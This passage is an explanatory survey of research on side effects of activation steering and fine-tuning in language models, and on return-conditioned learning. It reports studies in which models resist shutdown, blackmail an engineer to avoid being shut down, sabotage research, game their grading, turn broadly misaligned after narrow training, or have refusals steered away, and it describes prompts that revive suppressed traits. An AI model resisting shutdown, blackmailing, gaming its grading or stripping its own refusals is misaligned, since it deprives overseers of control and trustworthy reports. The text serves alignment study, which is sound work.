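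This makes it hard to say what a generator has learned. Roos and colleagues favour measuring what it has learned with a very large number of steps, because that follows the sampler's equations most exactly. But with guidance on, those equations describe a guided distribution, so the measurement would also need guidance turned off (w = 1). If two generators are compared using different samplers, the differences between them could mostly come from the samplers.

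### Off-target changes from steering

Language models have far more attributes to check than faces do. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to measure how steering for one safety goal affects others. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less and to show less demographic bias. Removing refusals tests how easily somebody could disable a safeguard.

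They compared five steering methods:

- **DIM** computes a difference of means and removes that component from the activations.
- **ACE** uses the same kind of direction but sets the component to a typical value for examples without the attribute.
- **CAA** computes a difference of means from multiple-choice questions and adds it after the user's instruction.
- **PCA** adds the direction along which the examples' activations vary most.
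- **LAT** finds the main direction of variation in the differences between randomly paired examples and adds it at many layers.

Siu and colleagues measured success as the improvement on the target, as a fraction of the improvement still possible. They measured off-target change as the root mean square of the changes on all the other tests. The table shows success divided by off-target change, so higher is better, and a negative number means that steering made the target worse.

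| Method | Refusal: Gemma | Refusal: Llama | Refusal: Qwen | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6.0 | 7.9 | 9.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| DIM | no figure | 6.7 | 4.6 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CAA | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| PCA | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| LAT | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

ACE and DIM were clearly best at removing refusals, but no method was best everywhere. The ratio can be high even for a method that does very little. For example, LAT scored above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, although no method achieved even a fifth of the possible improvement on bias.

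Steering most affected social behaviour, such as flattery and favouring particular brands, and judgements on moral and political questions. Average changes in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models, while changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. Some individual changes were much larger. Some social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right.

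Two directions can have a similar effect on the target and different effects elsewhere. In Llama, directions found with PCA and CAA both improved accuracy on factual questions by roughly half, but the PCA direction made the model more faithful to documents in the prompt, while the CAA direction made it less so. This shows the practical relevance of the argument that a model's outputs don't determine a unique steering vector.

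Siu and colleagues call their results descriptive. They hypothesize that models may store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, so that moving one disturbs others. Confounded examples are another possible cause. For refusal, Siu and colleagues took harmful requests from one collection and harmless instructions from another, and the two probably differ in topic and wording as well as in harm.

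### A reasoning vector that chose an answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) traced a steering failure to the examples used to build the steering vector. They gave language models a premise and a second statement, and asked whether the premise entails or contradicts the statement. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" every time, so it was almost always right on the entailment questions and always wrong on the contradiction questions.

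One attempt to repair a model's reasoning used a vector equal to its average activation on questions it got right minus its average on questions it got wrong. But the correct answer was "entailment" for nearly all the questions it got right and "contradiction" for nearly all the questions it got wrong. Success and the correct label varied together almost perfectly, much as in the dataset with only 0000 and 1111, so the vector could represent better reasoning, a preference for a label, or both.

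On the contradiction questions, steering raised accuracy from zero to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to 500 entailment questions. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. This drop is what we would expect if the vector made the model favor "contradiction" rather than reason better. The 100% accuracy came from adding the vector only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", which requires already knowing the answer.

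Several controls support this diagnosis:

- Adding a constant to the model's score for the answer label, with no steering vector, gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests, each with 100 questions.
- Steering only at the final answer label gave the full 100%, while steering only during the written reasoning before it gave 0%.
- Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers.
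- A linear map fitted between the two models' activations carried Llama's vector over to Qwen-3.5-9B, where it raised accuracy on the contradiction questions from 6.2% to 96.6%. A random map left accuracy at 6.2%.

A reasoning ability that both models represent in the same way could also explain the transfer to Qwen, so the transfer is weaker evidence than the test on the final label. In another control, which is harder to interpret, a vector computed after shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels also reached 100%. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the same confound. Random shuffling should mostly cancel the difference between the two kinds of question, but they rescaled every vector to a fixed length, which could have magnified whatever difference remained.

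It is also unclear why the vector favours "contradiction". The vector points from failures towards successes, and nearly all the successes were entailment questions, so one might have expected the opposite.

The evidence on steering strength is inconsistent. According to the paper's text, no strength fixed the contradictions without causing errors on the entailments, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy drops to 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test, so the diagnosis is well supported only at that strength.

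The problem is likely to recur whenever a model's errors fall mostly on one of two possible answers, because a vector computed from its successes and failures will then include a preference for one answer. Accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2% when the vector was the main direction of variation instead of a difference of means.

### Forecasting side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* examines whether off-target changes can be predicted before steering. The researchers studied 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could reliably steer (about 50 per model), they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. Another language model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of each score against steering strength measures the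 off-target change.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths. About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so longer answers don't fully explain the pattern.

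In answers written without steering, the leading pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores, so the side effects don't simply reproduce the correlations in the model's ordinary output. Some of the gap may be due to single answers being noisier than averages over 96 prompts.

Many pairs of behaviours also affected each other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Under the linear formula, one shared correlation can't produce opposite signs, since Cov(a,b)/Var(a) and Cov(a,b)/Var(b) always have the same sign. Confounding could still contribute, because each vector comes from its own set of contrasting prompts, which may have its own accidental correlations.

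The usual check before steering is to measure the cosine between two attribute directions. This cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant of the measure explained 23%. Directions with a small cosine to the refusal direction were no less likely to affect refusals than those with a larger one. As with age and glasses in StyleGAN, the fact that two directions are at right angles is not evidence that an edit is safe.

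The proposed forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It starts with the steering direction v of the first. A matrix W, fitted to activations from ordinary text, estimates what v becomes a few layers later. For the second behaviour, a linear probe r recognises the behaviour in those later activations. The predicted effect is

(Wv) · r.

For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. The usual strength of a behaviour's response to steering predicted the largest effects better than the method did.

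The matrix W could mislead because the researchers fit it by conditioning but used it to predict the effect of an intervention. To check, they steered the model and gave the probes the actual activation change. The forecasts improved only modestly in Gemma-3-12B and hardly at all in the other models, so most of the error came from the probes.

### Telling inherited correlation from damage

Pushing a model far enough along an attribute direction can spoil its output, whatever its training data looked like. When Shen and colleagues changed the gender of a face, small edits kept the person recognisable, but edits that went more than about 5 units from the gender boundary produced a different person. Fewer than one in a million randomly generated faces lie that far out, so the generator had almost no training there. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language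 Models* that high steering strengths can also degrade the text a language model produces.

Experimenters can't always tell which kind of change they are seeing. In StyleGAN's original space, turning a head a long way also changed the person's skin colour. The colour change could be damage, or it could reflect a weak correlation that only became visible at that distance.

If steering causes side effects only because of the size of the push, an equally large push in a random direction should cause them too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, a small fraction of the median side effect. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model may respond strongly to a direction it uses and barely respond to a random one of the same length.

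The way off-target change grows with strength also helps distinguish a correlation in the direction from damage to the output. A correlation should cause off-target change from the first small step, roughly in proportion to the change in the target, whereas damage should appear mainly at high strengths. In the forecasting study, which limited each behaviour to strengths at which the text stayed intact, most effects were close to linear. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues tested guidance on coloured digits, about two-thirds of the drift occurred between the two lowest scales, where pictures suffer least from overshooting. But a linear effect doesn't show where the correlation came from, and the vector of Yuan and Vlachos would have carried a preference for one answer at any strength.

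Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, off-target change often more than doubled, but steering also became more effective at removing refusals and reducing hallucination. The extra off-target change could come from damage to the model or from a harder push along a confounded direction, which would increase both the intended and the off-target change. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases kept most of the effectiveness for refusals and brought off-target change back to about its filtered level. This shows which prompts had the side effects, but not what caused them.

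The most convincing test changes the correlation in the classifier's training data and keeps the guidance otherwise the same. Kim and colleagues coloured digits red or green, with the share of red ranging from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the trained generator stayed within about 2 percentage points of these shares. They then guided it with two classifiers, one trained on the same data and one trained on data with the colours reversed. The first classifier increased the share of red among digits that were already mostly red, and the second decreased it. General damage from guidance would not be expected to change direction with the classifier's training data, so the drift must have come from the correlation that each classifier had learned.

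Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.2, because their training data are not public. Shifting the empty prompt showed that its skew towards women causes part of the drift. It is unknown whether that skew came from the training images or from an attempt to balance them during training.

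## Fine-tuning experiments in which traits are learned together

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a small extra dataset, often only a few hundred examples. Even if the original training data are secret, the experimenters choose every extra example and can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In many of these experiments, the extra data show one narrow trait, but other traits change too. The traits seem to be linked mostly because they occurred together in the original training data.

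### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges. Each one asked for a bird species and answered with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. After three passes through the data, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if the current date were in the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave 38 as the number of US states. That number was correct only from 1876 to 1889, whereas the bird names came from Audubon's *Birds of America*, published around 1838. The model seems to have learned the century in general, not the date of the names.

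Training a model on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training a model to name only Israeli dishes made its answers to political questions more favourable to Israel.

Every training question was about birds, so the data fit two descriptions equally well. The model could behave as if in the nineteenth century all the time (G, for general), or only when somebody asks about birds (B). By Bayes' rule,

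P(G | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | G) / P(data | B)] × [P(G) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right is about 1, so the result depends on which description was more plausible beforehand. Betley and colleagues suggest that the original training favours G, because it included many nineteenth-century speakers but none who spoke that way only when naming birds. They offer this as an explanation after the fact, and say they have no general theory for predicting how a new dataset will affect a model.

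Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, added contrasting examples to the old bird names. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on 600 requests for a bird, each with the name Michael in front and answered with an old name. The models then gave old-fashioned answers to at most 10% of general questions from "Michael". When the researchers added 20,000 bird requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, while the rate for other users stayed low. When all the training examples used current names, the rate was at most 4.9%, and some of those answers may not have been old-fashioned, because the model that judged them was lenient.

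A simple regression explains how adding modern answers could strengthen an old-fashioned trait. In the first 600 examples, the bird request and the name Michael always occur together, so the data determine only their combined effect. If training also penalises the squares of the weights, the larger feature gets most of the credit for that effect. If the bird request is five times as large a signal as the name, it gets 25/26 of the credit. A general question from Michael contains only the name, so it brings out only 1/26 of the trait. The added examples pair bird requests with modern answers, which shifts the credit to the name.

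The extra examples therefore separated two features that had always occurred together, as overlap is supposed to do. But they also produced a model that behaves strangely for one user, which a test with other names would miss. General instruction data had no such effect, presumably because it contained no bird requests to compare.

### Emergent misalignment

An earlier discovery, from 2025, is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the original case, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to promote anti-human views. Closely matched datasets without the bad behaviour did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code alone can't explain it. The effect was also weaker when the training examples presented the insecure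 code as educational, which gave an innocent reason for writing it.

Tan and colleagues produced a milder version without any harmful examples. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. They suggest that training on odd but harmless answers can move a model away from its usual helpful character, as if the answers were signs of ill intent.

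### Economics answers and views on other subjects

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that a business might use. They wrote 200 economics questions and had another model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible, and did not mention parties or politicians. After fine-tuning on each set, the researchers had a model score GPT-4.1's answers in ten other areas, including criminal justice and medicine, from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

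They did the same with smaller sets of practical advice. The table shows the average shift from the original model.

| Training answers | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

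The balanced answers also moved the model to the right, so some of the shift in the first row may come from the subject or the academic tone instead of the opinions. The gap of 0.354 between the left- and right-leaning economics models is better evidence of the opinions' effect. Both models were trained on answers to the same questions in the same tone, and the effects of anything the two sets share should largely cancel. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

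The training also had a side effect that would have been hard to anticipate: it changed the model's answers to non-political questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose right over left 45% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics raised this to 49%, and training on left-leaning economics lowered it to 36%. The choice between east and west did not change. Graham and colleagues think the shift may reflect a shallow association between words.

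They also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning. On economics, this moved the answers nearly as far as fine-tuning did. On other subjects, it usually moved them in the same direction but less far, and the right-leaning examples had little effect. Prompting is therefore a quick way to see the direction of a side effect, but it can badly understate the size.

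Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data helped only partly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten areas, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3-12B, where the shifts were −0.04 and +0.09.

### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Until recently, researchers found such datasets one at a time, by hand or by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) give an example from practice, a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. The researchers, based at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search. They picked eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking as if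 in the nineteenth century. They then looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would make a model show one of these behaviours more often.

The main method is an evolutionary search. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another step turns each description into examples. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and score the result. They keep the best descriptions, and the language model makes small changes to them for the next round. A second method uses reinforcement learning to train a generator of examples. Two others start from a "teacher" model that has been told to hold the trait. One collects the teacher's answers and removes any that hint at the trait, and the other selects existing answers that the instruction makes the teacher more likely to give.

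These methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger model that was not used in the search then rescored the fine-tuned models' answers. The researchers kept a dataset if the behaviour was clearly more frequent than in the original model and appeared in at least three answers, which left 6,575 datasets (72%). They also scored how natural and how surprising each dataset was but did not filter on those scores, so some of the datasets they kept are neither natural nor surprising.

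The second scoring used the same answers from the same training runs, so it could catch the first judge's errors but not a training run that happened to turn out well. A search that keeps the highest-scoring datasets will keep some that were lucky, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and Ye and colleagues report that some datasets lost their effect when training was repeated. But luck can't explain most of the collection. When they fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect three AI auditors all predicted, and 53% for those whose effect all three missed.

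The collection came from a search for side effects, so its size doesn't show how common they are in ordinary data. Researchers can still use it to test predictions. In one test, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from a selection of 64 datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Many datasets increased several behaviours, so there are two ways to count a correct answer.

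| | Named any behaviour that the dataset raised | Named the behaviour that the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A GPT-5.6 model | 86% | 57% |

The scores in the first column overstate everyone's skill. About 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them resist shutdown more often, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is more informative, and GPT-5.6 did much better than the researchers there too. The researchers' accuracy was closer to chance on datasets that looked more natural, falling from 22 points above chance on the least natural to 7 points above on the most natural.

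### How far a trait spreads

Once a trait has started to spread, a fairly simple rule often predicts how far it will go. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, or to flatter the user. They varied the settings of the training and measured how often each model showed the trait on the training topic and on others. The two rates approximately followed

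Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic).

Φ⁻¹ is the *probit* function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of topics. With α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, for example, the rule gives:

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Unsafe answers elsewhere |
|---|---|
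| 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 84% | 42% |
| 98% | 67% |

The linear formula for off-target change would produce this pattern if an answer is unsafe whenever a hidden score passes a threshold, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If training raises the average score by δ on medicine and by βδ on home repairs, the two rates of unsafe answers follow the probit rule exactly. This is only one possible mechanism.

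Across all five models, the rule explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison. In a stricter test, a line fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 for unsafe medical advice after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

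Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by making the model learn less on the training topic as well. Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, by a median of 0.28 in Qwen2.5-14B, so a model could learn the trait on one topic with less spread to others. But flattery was about as frequent on other topics as on the training topic, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

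### Learning one of two traits

Developers often want only one of the traits in their data. A set of code samples may have excellent documentation and also security holes, and removing every flawed sample would leave little to learn from. Tan and colleagues propose *inoculation prompting*, which explains the unwanted trait away during training. Their simplest example uses answers that are always in Spanish and always in capitals, when the developer wants only the capitals:

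1. Take a set of short maths questions and rewrite the answers in Spanish, in capital letters.
2. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples as usual.
4. Remove the instruction and ask the model ordinary questions.

Without step 2, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, and did both in ordinary conversation. When step 2 added an instruction about Spanish, the model answered in English and often still used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal letters. The method also worked on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Without any instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, it answered in French.

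Training pushes a model hardest towards outputs to which it gives a low probability. For a single choice between Spanish and English, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to Spanish. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction cuts 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. Capitals are still improbable with the instruction, so training continues to push the model towards them.

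To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these made-up facts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that described the flaws reduced general misalignment, while a similar one that left them out did not. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked as an inoculation for insecure code, answers written to game their grading, and the unusual tastes in art.

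Capitals never appear without Spanish in the maths answers, so the data alone can't separate the two traits. Inoculation prompting separates them by relying on the model's existing ability to write Spanish on request without using capitals. The method therefore needs an instruction that brings out the unwanted trait and little else.

### When the prompt becomes a trigger

Inoculation can weaken the wanted trait. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although this did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, cite an experiment in which inoculating a model against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy.

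The model may also keep the unwanted trait and show it in response to certain prompts. Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained "You write insecure code", even though that sentence had not appeared in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts which share keywords with the inoculation, or even negate it, can bring the trait back.

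Contrasting examples can make this worse, as with the bird names. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that game their grading, each with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was only 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed most of this misalignment.

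Whether a trait stays tied to its training prompt seems to depend partly on how unusual the prompt is. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models across four behaviours, 15 prompts and two base models. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, based on a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and the habit spread to other personas. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state. Prompts that moved the activations further tended to keep the behaviour more closely confined to the training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

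Zhao and colleagues then changed the suspected cause by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no special prompt. When they afterwards taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt, the gap in flattery between that prompt and others fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Matching the playful prompt to other characters, such as an angel or a competitor, also shrank the gap, but only to between 11 and 14 points. Closeness to the usual state may therefore matter, but any earlier training under the same prompt could explain some of the reduction.

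### Adding the missing examples

Two newer methods supply some of the combinations that the original data lack. An *inoculation adapter* replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights. Riché and colleagues train these weights on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, then attach them to the model, freeze them, and train a second set of weights on the mixed data. The frozen weights already produce the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second set to learn it. They then discard the first set and keep the second.

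This works even when no instruction could bring out the trait. In one test, all the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher the model didn't know. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because asking the model for a cipher it doesn't know has no effect. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unenciphered French.

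Over nine such tests, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. A version that learns when to apply each set of weights kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less, and more prompts could bring that trait back. The margins of error are wide, so the size of any advantage over older methods is uncertain.

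*Stratified inoculation* instead uses a few "clean" examples, which show only the wanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used datasets in which 5% of the examples were clean, and repeated these until they made up 25% of the training examples. In a run of 5,000 examples, that means using 250 clean examples five times each. The clean examples had varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and the other 75% had the usual inoculation prompt.

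In all six of their tests, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the same examples equally often improved plain inoculation too, but by less. Five repetitions of the small clean set worked about as well as making 25% or 50% of the data clean with no repetition. In a test where French was the wanted trait, the researchers used clean examples in ordinary English, and the model hardly spoke French without the inoculation prompt because it had tied the wanted trait to the prompt as well.

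Sorting flawed examples in with the clean ones brought the unwanted trait back, while leaving clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a developer should label an example clean only when fairly sure. The model will still show the unwanted trait if someone asks for it. Each test used matched answers made for the purpose, with one wanted and one unwanted trait, but real data may mix many traits in the same answer.

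### Training on reasons

Anthropic met a related problem when trying to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant also explained its choice.

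The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
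| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the tests. But they were as effective as 28 times as much data made to resemble the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests lowered the test scores without a matching improvement on that audit. The tests had stopped measuring the wider problem, and would have misled a developer who relied on them.

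An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may be acting on principle, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. Examples of good behaviour alone are consistent with both explanations, and including the assistant's reasons helps to distinguish them. But the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have changed the tone, care and quality of the advice as well as the reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

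Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In many of the stories, characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The researchers think this psychological health matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. To find out, they would need stories that separate psychological health from kindness and ethical behavior.

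## Requests for higher reward, greater skill or a later date

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers got more of a trait by choosing examples that showed it. Another method keeps the whole dataset, labels every example with a score, and trains a model to imitate the examples given their labels. The user then asks for a high score to get more skill or a higher reward. This is conditioning, and it is also extrapolation if the requested score is higher than any in the data.

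### High scores that came from luck

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of situations, or states, and its total reward is the *return*. *Return-conditioned* models, such as Decision Transformer, learn from a fixed set of records to predict

P(action | state, return).

To use one, somebody enters a high return and carries out the actions that the model predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong in a small gamble. The records contain three actions in equal numbers. The safe action always pays 1. The second action pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Among the records with a return of 1, two-thirds therefore come from the safe action and one-third from the second. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns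 an average of

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Selecting records with a return of 1 keeps the gambles that won and drops the ones that lost. The return depends on both choices and luck, and the model can repeat only the choices, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing about how the chance events turned out.

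Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that help predict the agent's actions but not the chance events. It then replaces each record's return with the average return of its group. In the gamble, each group could contain the records of one action, so the second action would get a label of −2.5 whether it won or lost. The table compares ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and CQL, a method that estimates the average value of each action. The best possible score is 1.

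| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

### When a requested return is achievable

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions for success. Actions must have nearly deterministic results, the user must ask for the right return, and the data must contain enough records with that return. Under these conditions, the average return falls short of the request by at most

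ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and α is the smallest share of records, from any starting state, that achieve the requested return. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one record in a thousand achieves the requested return, the limit rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. For a return higher than any in the data, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

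Asking a model for slightly too much reward can make it earn far less. In one example, one action always pays 0.99, while another pays 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 0.99 always takes the first action. A model asked for 1 always takes the second, because only that action ever paid 1, and it earns an average of 0.01.

Even without chance events, the method can need an enormous amount of data. In another example, the model learns to prefer the better first action only from returns so rare that finding one takes about 10^(H/2) records, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is ten billion. Because the method learns from whole records, it can't in general combine the good beginning of one with the good ending of another, whereas methods that estimate the value of each step can.

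### Imitating success

A simpler method is to train the model to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. For example, developers may have a language model generate many answers, then fine-tune it on the ones that pass a test. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this never lowers the success rate if the imitation is exact and the test measures the real goal.

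For a single choice, the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the share of attempts that use a given action, q the probability that the action succeeds, and ρ the overall success rate, which is the sum of pq over all actions. By Bayes' rule, the action makes up a share pq/ρ of the successes. A model that imitates the successes therefore has a success rate of

Σ (pq/ρ) · q = ρ + Var(q)/ρ.

A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. The relative gain, Var(q)/ρ², also equals a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, so a large change always brings a large gain. Russo calls the method conservative for this reason; when it fails, the model barely changes. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the data use them equally, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

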